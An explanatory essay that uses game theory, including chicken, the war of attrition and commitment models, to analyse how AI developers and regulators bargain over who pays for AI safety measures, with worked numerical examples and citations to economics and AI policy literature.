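# How the cost of AI safety measures is divided between developers and regulators: bargaining, commitment, waiting and cost sharing

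## What is being divided, and between whom?

An AI safety measure is any step that lowers the risk from an AI system but takes money or time, or reduces revenue. Examples include testing before release, outside audits, filters that block dangerous answers, protection against model theft, and a delayed launch. Either the developer or the regulator can pay for such a measure. The developer is the company that builds the model, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. The regulator is the public body, or the government behind it, that can require the measure, fund it or carry it out with its own staff. Both benefit from the measure, but each benefits more if the other pays for it.

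That conflict belongs to game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Economists have long applied it to regulators and the firms they oversee. The literature on AI is newer and covers related problems, such as races between developers or dealings between firms along a supply chain. There appears to be no published model in which an AI developer and a regulator bargain directly over how to divide the cost of safety measures, so any analysis of that bargain has to draw on both literatures.

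Improving AI safety depends on developers adopting existing methods as well as on inventing new ones. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and calls for stronger incentives and accountability so that developers adopt current best practices.

### What each side gains from safety

A developer has its own reasons to spend on safety. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a research review that grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit, pointed out that a company releasing risky models could lose its reputation and its users' trust, which may give it more reason to invest in safety than short-term competition suggests. Recruitment is another reason. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that many people joined Anthropic, the company he runs, because of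 some responsible practice it was known for, and that rivals took more interest in the practice after a few candidates gave them this reason. Amodei has an interest in telling this story, but the mechanism is plausible.

These reasons cover only the harm that comes back to the developer. Much of the harm falls on people who neither built nor bought the system, which economists call an externality. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second edition of the same review, give the example of an AI system used to make intimate images of someone without consent. The victim suffers psychological and social harm that the product's price does not include. An anonymous expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, applied the argument to human extinction. A developer stands to earn trillions of dollars from AI that could automate the whole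 economy, but would bear little of the loss if the same AI caused extinction, because nobody would be left to hold the developer liable.

Some of the benefit of a developer's safety spending also goes to other firms in the market. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies a language model to several competing firms, which build products on it. The supplier may spend too little on safety because these firms do not fully compensate it for the value its spending creates. Bengio and colleagues note that a developer that delays a release for more testing also risks losing market share to a less careful competitor.

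Nobody has measured the resulting shortfall well, so any estimate of its size is a guess, although the direction of the effect is fairly certain. The *International AI Safety Report* said in 2025 that direct studies of safety investment in the AI market were lacking, and it based its concern on economic theory and evidence from other fields.

The regulator's interest starts with the harm that the developer does not count. But the regulator may still be reluctant to pay for safety measures. Money for testing AI models comes out of a budget that also has to fund other things, and Bengio and colleagues observe that governments increasingly see AI as economically and strategically important, so they too may hesitate over measures that slow their own companies.

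### What the bill contains

Some costs of safety measures are easier than others for one side to shift to the other. Direct spending on wages, computing time and auditors' fees is the simplest. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, gives examples of what this money buys. For models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, the company plans to maintain classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers), access controls for trusted users, red-teaming (simulated attacks on its own defences), rewards for outsiders who report flaws, and security controls. Most of these produce invoices or payroll entries, which a government could in principle reimburse.

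A developer that is delayed loses the sales it would have made and perhaps its place in the market. There is no invoice for these losses, so both sides can dispute the amount indefinitely. A safeguard can also reduce revenue without causing any delay, by making the product worse. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, warn that strict content rules could make models refuse complex or sensitive topics and so limit their use as teaching tools or research assistants.

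The regulator has costs even when the developer pays for the measure itself. An agency needs legal authority, technical expertise and a budget to check compliance, and Curl and Rozenshtein point out that without these a requirement may go unenforced. They add that the certainty of getting caught deters far more than the severity of the penalty. If that holds for AI companies, a government cannot save on inspectors by raising fines.

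Governments have several ways of placing the cost:

| Way of placing the cost | Who does the safety work | Who pays first |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate: a legal duty on the developer to take the measure at its own expense | The developer, or an auditor it hires | The developer |
| Levy: a charge on developers that funds public safety work | The regulator | The developers |
| Subsidy: public money for a measure that the developer takes | The developer | The government, wholly or partly |
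| Liability: damages that a company owes after harm occurs | Any party that expects to owe damages | The victim, until a court orders someone else to pay |
| Public provision: safety work out of the public budget | The regulator | The government |

The last column includes the word "first" because a company may recover its costs through higher prices. Under liability, victims have to bear the harm and then seek compensation through proceedings that, in Curl and Rozenshtein's description, may be slow, expensive and uncertain, and people without lawyers or with small individual losses may get nothing. AI harms are also often hard to trace to one design choice, and several companies share responsibility for the finished system. Liability leaves the externality in place to the extent that victims go uncompensated.

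Some tools combine these forms. A government that buys AI systems can set safety standards for its suppliers, and it then pays for safety through the purchase price.

### Who does the work and who pays for it

Tort law, the law of compensation for injuries, holds that liability should fall on the "least-cost avoider", the party that can prevent a harm most cheaply and effectively. Curl and Rozenshtein apply this principle to AI and find that it is open to dispute who that party is. Suppose a system produces plausible but false medical information and a user relies on it. The developer could have trained the model to be more careful, the company that deployed it could have added warnings, the platform that carried the text could have labelled it, and the user could have checked it. For unpredictable failures like this, Curl and Rozenshtein lean towards holding developers and deployers liable.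 For deliberate misuse, they suggest the user may be the better target. For material that is harmful in any context, such as child sexual abuse images, they consider making every company in the chain liable together.

Under tort law, the party that should act also pays, because the threat of paying makes it act. A government with other instruments can separate the two. Suppose a developer can test a model for 6, while a public laboratory would need 9 because it would first have to gain access and learn how the model works. Having the developer run the test saves 3 whether the government subsidizes the full 6, which puts the cost on taxpayers, or mandates the test, which puts it on the developer. The least-cost avoider principle is therefore a good guide to who should do the work, but a much weaker guide to who should pay for it.

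### A worked example

In an invented example of this conflict, a safety measure costs 6. It is worth 8 to the developer, which counts the customers, staff and lawsuits at stake, and 12 to the regulator, which counts the harm to the public. Each side discounts the future at 10% a year, so a gain one year away is worth roughly nine-tenths of the same gain today.

Each side can pay or hold out, which means refusing to pay in the hope that the other side will. A side's payoff is its benefits minus its costs. If the developer pays alone, its payoff is 8 minus 6, or 2, and the regulator gets 12. If the regulator pays alone, it gets 6 and the developer gets 8. If both hold out, nobody takes the measure and both get 0. If both offer to pay at once, we assume they split the cost evenly. The table gives the developer's payoff first.

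| | Regulator pays | Regulator holds out |
|---|---|---|
| Developer pays | 5 and 9 | 2 and 12 |
| Developer holds out | 8 and 6 | 0 and 0 |

A best response is the choice that gives a side its highest payoff, given what the other side does. The developer's best response is to pay when the regulator holds out, because 2 is more than 0, and to hold out when the regulator pays, because 8 is more than 5. Likewise, the regulator's best response is to pay when the developer holds out, because it would rather keep 6 than have nothing happen, and to hold out when the developer pays, because 12 is more than 9.

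An equilibrium is a pair of choices in which neither side can gain by changing its choice alone. Two pairs of definite choices in the table meet this condition. In one, the developer pays and the regulator holds out; in the other, the regulator pays and the developer holds out. The joint gain is 14 in both, which is the combined value of 20 less the cost of 6. Each side is better off by 6 when the other pays, so the amount in dispute equals the cost of the measure.

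Game theorists call this structure chicken, after the contest in which two drivers steer at each other and each hopes the other will swerve. Each side wants to hold out until the other gives way, but both do worst if neither gives way. The temptation to wait is strong even after discounting, since a developer that waited a year and then saw the regulator pay would value that result at a little over 7 today, compared with 2 if it paid now.

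In a negotiation, the disagreement point is what each side gets if they reach no agreement. In the simplest version of the example, this is 0 for both, because nobody takes the measure without a deal. A regulator with the legal power to impose a mandate has a better fallback, because it can make the developer pay for the measure. The disagreement point is then 12 for the regulator and 2 for the developer.

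### When neither side would pay alone

If the cost rises from 6 to 15 and the two valuations stay the same, the measure is still worth taking, since its combined value of 20 exceeds 15. An even split would leave the developer with 0.5 and the regulator with 4.5. But a developer that paid alone would lose 7, and a regulator that paid alone would lose 3. Each side now does better by holding out whatever the other does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma, and the only equilibrium is that neither side pays and the measure is not taken.

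The essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* uses the standard labels for the four payoffs: T (temptation) for holding out while the other side cooperates, R (reward) when both cooperate, P (punishment) when neither does, and S (sucker) for cooperating alone. A prisoner's dilemma requires T > R > P > S. In the example with a cost of 6, the developer's payoffs are T = 8, R = 5, S = 2 and P = 0. S is now greater than P, and this change alone makes the game chicken.

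When a measure is worth 8 to the developer and 12 to the regulator, the bargaining between them depends on what it costs. Below 8, either would pay for it alone if necessary. Between 8 and 12, only the regulator would, so the developer can safely hold out. Between 12 and 20, neither would pay alone, but some division of the cost would leave both better off. Left to itself, the developer would never spend more than 8, so it would pass over a measure that costs 10 even though it is worth 20 to the two sides together.

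Whether the two sides are playing chicken or a prisoner's dilemma matters for policy. In chicken, one side is eventually willing to pay for the safety measures, and the danger is the time lost while both wait. In a prisoner's dilemma, waiting achieves nothing, so the two sides need an enforceable agreement or a binding rule.

Published work on AI often starts from the prisoner's dilemma, but some of it shows how much the choice of game depends on the payoffs. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to sort the 1,612 entries in a catalogue of AI risks by which of six basic games could describe them. The model judged that 604 entries involved a real strategic interaction, and these fitted three of the games on average. Its instructions favoured inclusion, so the average somewhat overstates the ambiguity. The paper also briefly compares the dealings of a regulator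 and a firm to a prisoner's dilemma with unequal power. They could be in that game, but if safety measures cost little enough, they are playing chicken instead.

Some real measures do look like ones a developer will pay for alone. When it announced version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic (2026) said it had introduced its safeguards against chemical and biological misuse unilaterally and "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company". In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) committed the company to giving outside evaluators access like that of employees, whatever its rivals did, and a later essay by Amodei says the work has begun. A company that pays for a measure without being compelled to has presumably judged it worth the cost. The game is chicken only if a government would have paid had the company refused, which is a separate question.

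Other measures are beyond what a single company will take on. In the same announcement, Anthropic cites the research organisation RAND, which considers its own highest standard for protecting a model against theft currently unattainable and likely to require help from national security agencies. The other main example is slowing development. Amodei wants developers in democratic countries to agree on limits, and says that some forms of coordination would need government support because they are legally difficult. In its current policy, Anthropic explains the reluctance to act alone by saying that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

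In that last case the players are rival developers, and the regulator is an outside party that could bind them all. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls this situation a prisoner's dilemma. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* disputes that label even in this case. In its model, if losing control of the AI is nine times as bad as winning the race is good, each side prefers restraint once the chance of losing control exceeds 10%, provided it can trust the other to show restraint too.

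A company can also change which measures it will take alone and which it leaves to collective action. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, notes that the new policy only recommends to the whole industry some measures that the older one presented as unilateral commitments. Anthropic gives reasons for the change, and they may well be right. But the company makes this division itself and gains when others share the expense, so an outsider has trouble telling whether a developer cannot afford a measure alone or is holding out for others to contribute.

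## What happens if each side waits for the other to pay?

A side that waits for the other to pay is betting that the other will. The simplest model of this is the game of chicken, also called the snowdrift game, in which each side decides once without knowing the other's choice. Fic, Bastian and colleagues (2024) use the name snowdrift and give the game's payoffs in general form in *Compartment model of strategy-dependent time delays in replicator dynamics*.

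Let b_D be the developer's benefit from a safety measure, b_R the regulator's benefit, and c the cost. In the running example these are 8, 12 and 6. The payoffs, with the developer's first, are:

| | Regulator pays | Regulator holds out |
|---|---|---|
| Developer pays | b_D − c/2 and b_R − c/2 | b_D − c and b_R |
| Developer holds out | b_D and b_R − c | 0 and 0 |

As long as c is smaller than both benefits, the running example still has its two equilibria, and in each of them one side pays alone. The two sides can't tell from the payoffs which equilibrium to expect.

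A third equilibrium is mixed, meaning that each side pays with some probability. A side leaves its choice to chance only if paying and holding out are worth the same to it, so each side's probability has to be the one that makes the other side indifferent. Suppose the regulator pays with probability q. A developer that pays gets b_D − c, plus a saving of c/2 if the regulator pays too, so its expected payoff is b_D − c + qc/2. A developer that holds out expects qb_D. The two are equal when

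q = (b_D − c) / (b_D − c/2).

In the example, the regulator pays with probability 2/5. The same reasoning, with b_R in place of b_D, shows that the developer pays with probability 2/3. Fic and colleagues use one formula for both players because the players get the same benefit.

Neither side pays in 20% of cases (1/3 × 3/5). The developer pays alone in 40%, the regulator pays alone in 13%, and both pay in the remaining 27%. The expected payoffs are 3.2 for the developer and 8 for the regulator, a total of 11.2 out of the 14 available. The probabilities can also describe how unsure each side is about the other's decision, so the result makes sense even if neither side chooses at random.

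### Waiting as a contest

A model with a single decision suits a safety measure that is useless after a certain date, such as a test that has to precede a launch. In most other cases, a side that refuses to pay this year can still pay next year. Game theorists model this as a war of attrition, a contest that harms both sides for as long as it lasts and ends when one gives in. Biologists used the model for animals that fight over a prize until one leaves, though the results below come from economics and political science. Doreswamy and Horstmanshof (2025), in *Serious Games*, apply the war of attrition to AI, but to contests between humans and AI systems, not between developers and regulators.

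In the simplest version, neither side gets anything until one gives in and pays the whole cost, and then both receive their benefits. Waiting hurts them only because a later payoff is worth less than an earlier one. Both discount the future at a rate r, here 10% a year.

The concession rate is the chance per unit of time that a side gives in, if neither has yet done so. To derive it, consider a developer that could pay now or wait one more day. Paying now is worth b_D − c. Waiting a day postpones that payoff, which costs the developer r(b_D − c) at an annual rate. But the regulator might give in during the day, and the developer would then save c. The developer is indifferent between paying and waiting when the expected saving equals the cost of the delay, which requires

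regulator's concession rate = r(b_D − c)/c.

The regulator faces the same choice, so

developer's concession rate = r(b_R − c)/c.

*Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon, 1998) derives rates of the same form for two states that hold out over a treaty's terms.

In the example, the regulator gives in at a rate of 0.1 × 2/6, or 0.033 a year, and the developer at a rate of 0.1 × 6/6, or 0.1 a year. The combined rate is 0.133 a year, so the expected delay is 1/0.133, or 7.5 years. There is a 51% chance that neither side has paid after five years and a 26% chance after ten. The chance that the developer gives in first is 0.1/0.133, or 75%.

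A delay of this length loses much of the measure's value. Each side is willing to pay at the start, so its expected payoff from the contest is what it would get by doing so, which is 2 for the developer and 6 for the regulator. The total is 8, compared with 14 if either had paid immediately. The expected loss of 6 equals the cost of the measure, and this holds for any benefits and any discount rate. If both sides discounted the future at 20% a year, for example, they would wait half as long on average but lose twice as much from each year of delay.

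Cheap measures have much shorter expected delays. With the same two benefits, the expected delay is 15 months for a measure that costs 2 and almost 12 years for one that costs 7.

### Which side gives in

In the equilibrium above, the developer usually gives in first, although it values safety less and delay hurts it less. It loses 0.2 for each year of waiting, while the regulator loses 0.6.

This is because each side's concession rate depends on the other side's stake. A regulator that loses a lot each year will keep waiting only if the developer is fairly likely to give in soon. If the regulator's benefit rose from 12 to 18, its concession rate would stay at 0.033, while the developer's would double to 0.2. Myatt (2005), in *Instant Exit from the Asymmetric War of Attrition*, calls this kind of equilibrium "quirky". Myatt adds that Kornhauser, Rubinstein and Wilson found it troubling in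 1989 and suggested that the weaker player should concede immediately. The weaker player is the side that loses more by fighting, relative to what it could win, which in the example is the regulator.

Immediate concession is also an equilibrium. If the regulator is sure that the developer will never pay, it does best to pay at once and take its 6. A developer that expects this has no reason to pay. The roles can also be reversed. Hendricks, Weiss and Wilson (1988), in *The War of Attrition in Continuous Time with Complete Information*, show that there are always some asymmetric equilibria without randomness, whereas mixed ones exist only under certain conditions. Georgiadis, Kim and Kwon (2019), in *The Absence of Attrition in the War of Attrition under Complete Information*, question the usual focus on mixed equilibria in cases where payoffs fluctuate and the two sides differ.

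In intermediate cases, one side pays at the start with some probability, and if it does not, both continue at the rates derived above. If the regulator pays immediately with probability one half, for example, the developer's expected payoff rises from 2 to 5 and the regulator's stays at 6. A model in which both sides know everything about each other therefore allows any expected delay from zero to 7.5 years, with either side paying, which is too wide a range to be a useful prediction.

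*Asymmetric Equilibria in the War of Attrition* (Nalebuff and Riley, 1985) finds that a continuum of asymmetric equilibria generally still remains when each side's stake is private. Myatt finds that any one of three changes to the model leaves a single equilibrium: a small chance that a player has to fight forever, a distant time limit, or a change in how the winner's costs work. As the change becomes vanishingly small, the player whom others perceive as clearly weaker gives in at once, even if its true stake is higher.

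In the running example, suppose each side thinks there is a 1% chance that the other will never pay. A side that can pay will not wait forever for one that might never pay, so it will have paid by some date. That date must be the same for both sides, because once a side is certain that the other will never pay, it has no reason to keep waiting.

At a concession rate of 0.1, the chance that the developer is still holding out falls to 1% after 46 years. At the regulator's rate of 0.033, the same fall takes 138 years. Both sides can reach 1% at the same time only if the regulator gives in at the start with a probability of about 95%. If the doubt is 0.1% instead of 1%, the probability rises to 99%. The concession rates are unchanged, but the regulator now almost always pays at the start, whereas before the doubt was introduced the developer paid three times in four.

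This prediction depends on how believable it is that each side will never pay. Suppose the developer's chance of never paying stays at 1%, but the regulator's is 50%, perhaps because its legislature has given it no money for safety work. The developer is then the one that gives in at the start, with a probability of 92%. The roles switch when the regulator's chance of never paying passes about 22%.

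*The impact of perceived strength in the war of attrition* (Myatt, 2025) finds that small differences in perceived strength have large effects, and that a player tends to be stronger when others are more uncertain about it. If this applies to AI, a developer may gain from keeping outsiders unsure how much a delay would cost it.

Myatt acknowledged in 2005 that a theory in which the weaker side gives in immediately doesn't explain long standoffs. In the same model, players do fight when they look nearly alike from the outside, and when the doubt is more than tiny, the weaker one leaves quickly rather than instantly. *Continuing Wars of Attrition* (Agastya and McAfee, 2006) offers another explanation, in which a player has to win a series of battles to win the war. The players fight to the end in one kind of equilibrium and stop fighting in the other.

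### Hidden costs and unequal burdens

Economists have studied long standoffs most closely in public finance. Alesina and Drazen (1989), in *Why Are Stabilizations Delayed?*, ask why countries let large deficits and high inflation continue when everyone knows the policy has to change. In their model, two groups agree that taxes must rise but disagree about who should pay them. Until one group gives in, the government covers part of the deficit through inflation or other taxes that hurt both groups. The group that gives in then pays more than half of the new taxes.

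Each group knows its own loss from delay, but it knows only the other group's possible losses and how likely each is. It waits as long as the chance that the other group is about to give in, multiplied by the taxes it would save, is greater than its loss from waiting a little longer. A group with the highest possible loss gives in at once. As time passes and neither gives in, each group learns that the other's loss must be below a certain level, so it becomes less hopeful of an early concession and eventually gives in itself.

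In this version, the group that suffers more from delay gives in first. Delay arises only if the groups are uncertain about each other. If everyone knew which group suffered more, that group would give in immediately.

Alesina and Drazen also find that the expected delay grows as the group that gives in pays a larger share of the new taxes. If it pays exactly half, neither group gains by waiting, and the country stabilizes at once. In the running example, the side that gives in pays everything, the most unequal division possible. A guaranteed even split would leave the developer with 5 and the regulator with 9 from the first day. But the groups in Alesina and Drazen's model do not bargain over the split, which is fixed from outside. The model therefore explains why an even split would end the waiting, but not how the two sides could arrive at one.

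The historical cases behind the model fit it fairly well. In France, Raymond Poincaré's successful programme of 1926 closely resembled his unsuccessful one of 1924. The Israeli government had earlier rejected many parts of the plan it adopted in July 1985. In France in 1926, and in Italy a few years before, stabilization came when the political right had consolidated power, and the burden fell disproportionately on the working class. A war of attrition would produce this pattern, because a side that has waited long enough accepts terms it once refused. But Alesina and Drazen used these episodes to motivate their model, so the fit is not an independent test of it.

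Alesina, Ardagna and Trebbi (2006), in *Who Adjusts and When?*, test the war of attrition model with data from many countries. They find that stabilizations are more likely during a crisis, when a new government takes office, and when the government is strong, for example because one party holds a large majority. These findings are consistent with the model, although a crisis could also prompt governments to act for reasons unrelated to who pays.

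The two conditions for long delays may well hold for AI safety. A developer knows the cost of postponing its release much better than a government does, and a government knows better than a developer how much risk it will tolerate. The burden is also very unequal whenever one side has to pay for the whole measure. But nobody has estimated concession rates for AI developers or regulators, and the delay of 7.5 years was calculated from invented numbers.

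### Agreements that are meant to last

Some safety measures are one-off purchases, and others are standing arrangements, such as a rule about who pays for testing every new model. Fearon's work on treaties suggests that the two sides will hold out longer over a standing arrangement.

In Fearon's model, two states choose between two deals. Both prefer either deal to none, but they disagree about which is better, and they hold out until one concedes. They then have to keep to the deal, although each could gain for a while by breaking it. Scholars of international cooperation had mostly studied this second stage and concluded that states cooperate more easily when they care about the future, because they have more to lose from retaliation.

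Fearon accepts this for the second stage but finds the opposite effect in the first. If states care about the future, the better deal is worth more to them because they will enjoy it for longer. They also lose less by waiting, since an agreement next year is worth almost as much as one today. Both effects make them hold out longer, and the expected delay grows without limit as the discount rate approaches zero.

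The delay is not always long. In Fearon's example, a state's preferred deal is 20% better for it than the other deal, and leaders discount the future at 10% a year. The states then agree within a year about 63% of the time, even in the equilibrium with the most delay. In another version, neither state knows how much the other suffers without an agreement, and the expected delay is about 1.08 divided by the discount rate, or almost 11 years at 10%. The state that suffers less holds out longer and gets its preferred deal.

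The running example can include this effect if the benefits and costs arrive year by year. Suppose a testing programme is worth 0.8 a year to the developer and 1.2 to the regulator, and costs 0.6 a year to run. If it continues forever, these amounts are worth 8, 12 and 6 today, and the concession rates are the same as before. But suppose the developer will retire the model in five years, after which the tests have no value. The rate at which someone gives in then starts at 0.34 a year, compared with 0.13 for the permanent programme, and rises as the end date approaches. So a government that wants testing to start soon may do better to settle who pays for one model than for all future ones, although it will have to negotiate again.

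Fearon argues that parties who expect no agreement to hold have no reason to bargain seriously, and may even accept the other side's terms with no intention of honouring them. A quick agreement on AI safety could therefore mean that its terms do little to bind either side.

Fearon's main simplification is that only two deals are possible. Real negotiators can usually compromise, and models with many possible deals typically predict immediate agreement when the two sides know each other's stakes. These models can predict delay when the stakes are private, because a side can hold out to prove that it can bear the wait. Fearon also notes that in studies of labour strikes, war-of-attrition models tend to fit the data better than models in which the two sides make a continuous series of offers.

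### When delay raises the risk of harm

While the two sides wait, people may suffer harm that no later payment can undo. The example so far has counted only the delay in the safety measure's benefits. Suppose this harm adds 0.1 a year to the developer's cost of waiting and 0.6 a year to the regulator's. The regulator's concession rate then rises to (0.2 + 0.1)/6, or 0.05, and the developer's rises to (0.6 + 0.6)/6, or 0.2. The expected delay falls from 7.5 years to 4.

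Which side this harm pushes to give in depends on the model. In the equilibrium with constant concession rates, harm to the public mainly makes the developer give in faster, for the same odd reason as before. In Alesina and Drazen's model, the side that suffers more gives in sooner, so harm that falls mostly on the public weakens the regulator's position. This model assumes that each side is unsure of the other's costs, which seems closer to the situation in AI. If it is, making the developer liable for harm during the delay would push it to pay earlier.

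The concession rates also depend on the harm each side is suffering now. Harm expected in later years does not affect them, because a side that waits today can still pay before that harm arrives. Two sides that foresee serious harm may therefore keep waiting while the present harm is small. This reasoning fails if the measure takes years to prepare, because payment may then come too late to prevent the harm.

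Anything that makes waiting more bearable can prolong it. Alesina and Drazen give the example of indexation, which adjusts wages and other payments for inflation. It protects people from some of the damage and so, other things equal, delays the reform that would end the inflation. A temporary safeguard on an AI model could similarly prolong a dispute over a permanent one, though the harm it prevents in the meantime might still justify it.

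If delay also risks an irreversible accident, after which the measure is worthless and both sides get 0, the yearly chance of that accident works like an addition to the discount rate. Fearon makes a similar point about negotiations among several states, where the others may reach an agreement without a state that holds out.

With an accident risk of 5% a year, the concession rates in the example rise by half, to 0.05 and 0.15. The two sides give in sooner, but there is still a 20% chance that the accident happens before either pays. With a risk of 20% a year, the concession rates are three times their original level, and the chance that the accident comes first is 33%. The two sides would give in sooner still if the accident also caused them direct losses. Losses to people whom neither side takes into account would not make them give in any sooner.

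## Does committing first make the other side pay?

Each side gains if it can convince the other that it will never pay. One way is to make a commitment, a step that makes it impossible or harmful for that side to change its position later.

In the running example, if the developer commits first to not paying, the regulator pays alone, and the payoffs are 8 for the developer and 6 for the regulator. If the regulator commits first, the developer pays alone, and the payoffs are 2 for the developer and 12 for the regulator. Each side's payoff is therefore 6 higher when it commits first than when the other side does.

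Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960) that negotiators can gain by giving up their freedom to compromise. For example, union leaders may stir up their members before wage talks so that the leaders would lose their posts if they accepted less than the wage they had promised. The employer then has to meet that wage or face a strike. The tactic works only if the employer learns of the constraint and believes in it before making its own commitment.

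### When both sides commit

The table shows the payoffs, with the developer's first, if both sides decide at the same time whether to commit. If both bind themselves not to pay, nobody takes the measure and both get 0. If neither commits, they play the original game of chicken, which was worth 3.2 to the developer and 8 to the regulator when each was unsure what the other would do.

| | Regulator commits | Regulator stays free |
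|---|---|---|
| Developer commits | 0 and 0 | 8 and 6 |
| Developer stays free | 2 and 12 | 3.2 and 8 |

The earlier choice of whether to commit is also a game of chicken, because each side wants to commit only if the other doesn't. In the mixed equilibrium, the developer commits with 40% probability and the regulator with 71%. Nobody takes the measure in 32% of cases, compared with 20% when commitment was impossible. The expected payoffs fall to 2.4 and 7.2, so being able to commit leaves both sides worse off unless one of them can clearly do so first.

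*A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (Crawford, 1982) explains how rival commitments can end in impasse even when both sides are rational. Each side makes a demand before it knows how costly it would be to back down. If the demands clash, each side learns its own cost, but not the other's, and decides whether to stick to its demand. *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta, 2011) summarizes Crawford's result that every equilibrium carries some risk of impasse when a high cost of backing down is unlikely.

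Weak commitments guarantee a risk of impasse. Intuitively, a side risks little by making a tough demand if the other side will probably back down, so both sides make one. The same happens in a simpler version of the running example, where each attempt to commit holds with some probability and both sides then see which attempts have held. If that probability is below 40%, each side does better by trying to commit, whatever the other does. At 30%, both attempts hold in 9% of cases, and the two sides reach an impasse.

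Weak commitments also have less effect on who gets what. Tatur's *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments* finds that as both sides' power to commit shrinks towards zero, the outcome approaches the generalized Nash bargaining solution, a standard formula for dividing the gains from an agreement.

A commitment to refuse holds only if the penalty for backing down is larger than the gain from giving in. A developer facing a regulator that will never pay gains 2 by giving in, so any penalty above 2 will hold it to its refusal. The regulator would gain 6 in the same position, so it needs a penalty above 6. A smaller penalty is enough to bind the developer because it has less to gain from the measure.

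A moderate demand makes the other side more likely to give up its commitment. If the developer offers to pay 2 of the 6, the regulator gains 8 by accepting, so it would hold out for more only if the penalty for breaking its commitment were above 8.

### Who can make a credible commitment

A developer's refusal to pay for a safety measure is hard to believe when the measure is worth more to the developer than it costs. In the example, the developer would gain 2 by changing its mind once the regulator had also refused. To make its refusal credible, the developer needs an outsider who can punish it for changing its mind, such as a business partner whose contract penalizes a late launch. A policy that the company writes for itself is a weaker commitment. Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy propose changes, and the board approves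 them after consulting its Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company has to publish each change, so the main penalty for breaking its commitment is damage to its reputation.

An agency's refusal to pay is more credible than its threats to enforce a rule. It cannot spend money that the legislature has not granted, but the legislature can overrule it on enforcement. *Self-Financing Environmental Mechanisms* (Breitscheidel and Gersbach, 2005) gives a US example. The Environmental Protection Agency had planned to ask states to file preliminary plans by 1999 for reducing haze in specially protected areas. In 1998, Congress put a provision in a highway bill that delayed the first steps by six to nine years.

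A legislature can commit itself by passing a law, since repealing one takes time and votes. Breitscheidel and Gersbach assume that a legal framework binds a regulator for a while, whereas the regulator can adjust tax and subsidy rates frequently. This difference seems real, but it is one of degree. Congress weakened and postponed the Clean Air Act's emission standards in 1977, seven years after passing the Act.

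### How firms make a regulator relent

A regulator can order the developer to pay, but it has to enforce the order after the developer has decided whether to comply. *Markets and regulatory hold-up problems* (Gersbach and Glazer, 1999) shows how firms can exploit this. Many environmental rules work only if firms first make irreversible investments that reduce the cost of compliance. By refusing to invest, a firm may force the regulator to void the rule.

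In the running example, the regulator first announces that from next year developers may release a new model only with the safety measure in place. The developer then decides whether to spend the 6. A year later, the regulator sees what the developer has done and decides whether to enforce the rule.

Suppose the developer has spent nothing on the safety measure. If the regulator enforces the rule by keeping the model off the market, it avoids a harm it values at 12 but deprives the public of benefits worth, say, 20, for a net payoff of −8. Dropping the rule gives the regulator 0, and paying for the measure gives it 6. The regulator therefore pays, and the developer gets 8 instead of the 2 it would have had by complying. The threat to block the model is credible only if the public would lose less than 6 without the model, so a mandate is least credible for the models that the public most wants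 to use.

If the measure costs 15, the regulator would lose 3 by paying for it, so it drops the rule and nobody takes the measure. Gersbach and Glazer describe this outcome.

This can happen even when the regulator always does what is best for society at the time, as in Breitscheidel and Gersbach's model. Two firms can each invest a fixed sum to eliminate their emissions. The regulator can't punish them directly for not investing, because a court could not verify the investment, but it can tax emissions. The prospect of a high tax would give the firms a strong reason to invest. But if they haven't invested, a high tax also reduces output, which hurts consumers. The best rate for society at that point may be too low to make investing worthwhile, and the firms know this in advance.

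Breitscheidel and Gersbach note that the government repeatedly delayed the Clean Air Act's 1970 standards, and that the 1977 amendment followed industry claims that the standards would shut down factories. In 1988, the government delayed the standards for the next year's cars. These retreats are consistent with firms holding back on purpose, but also with the standards really being out of reach. The tactic works partly because the regulator often can't tell which is true.

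Gersbach and Glazer find that an emissions tax alone may not solve the problem, but tradeable permits can. With permits, there is an equilibrium in which all firms invest and the government goes ahead with the regulation, even if no firm trades permits and the permit price is low.

Breitscheidel and Gersbach propose a different remedy, in which a firm that pollutes pays a tax that goes to a rival that doesn't. Each firm has a reason to invest in cutting pollution, to avoid subsidizing its competitor. If every firm invests, none pays the tax, and the regulator needs no money of its own. The scheme can lead both firms to invest when they compete by choosing how much to produce, but at most one when they sell identical goods and compete on price.

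An AI version would charge developers whose models lack a safeguard and give the money to those whose models have it. The environmental scheme relies on a regulator being able to measure emissions even when it can't verify investments. The reverse may be true of AI, because an auditor can count the money spent on testing, but nobody can measure the remaining risk nearly as well as emissions. A developer could then collect the subsidy for a safeguard that does little.

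The regulator can also break its word. Suppose a measure costs 10, and the regulator promises to reimburse half once the developer has built it. The developer would gain 3 if the regulator paid and lose 2 if it didn't. But once the measure is built, the regulator gets its benefit of 12 whether or not it pays, so a developer that doubts the promise will not build. Breitscheidel and Gersbach mention a similar worry about energy policy. In 2002, the British government considered changing the rules on burning biomass with coal, which would have lowered the price of renewable energy certificates and made investment in renewable power less profitable.

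### Promising to be safe during a race

A developer can also bind itself to pay. Whether this is wise depends partly on its rivals, who may overtake it while it spends time on safety. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models this problem as a race between developers to dominate a market through AI.

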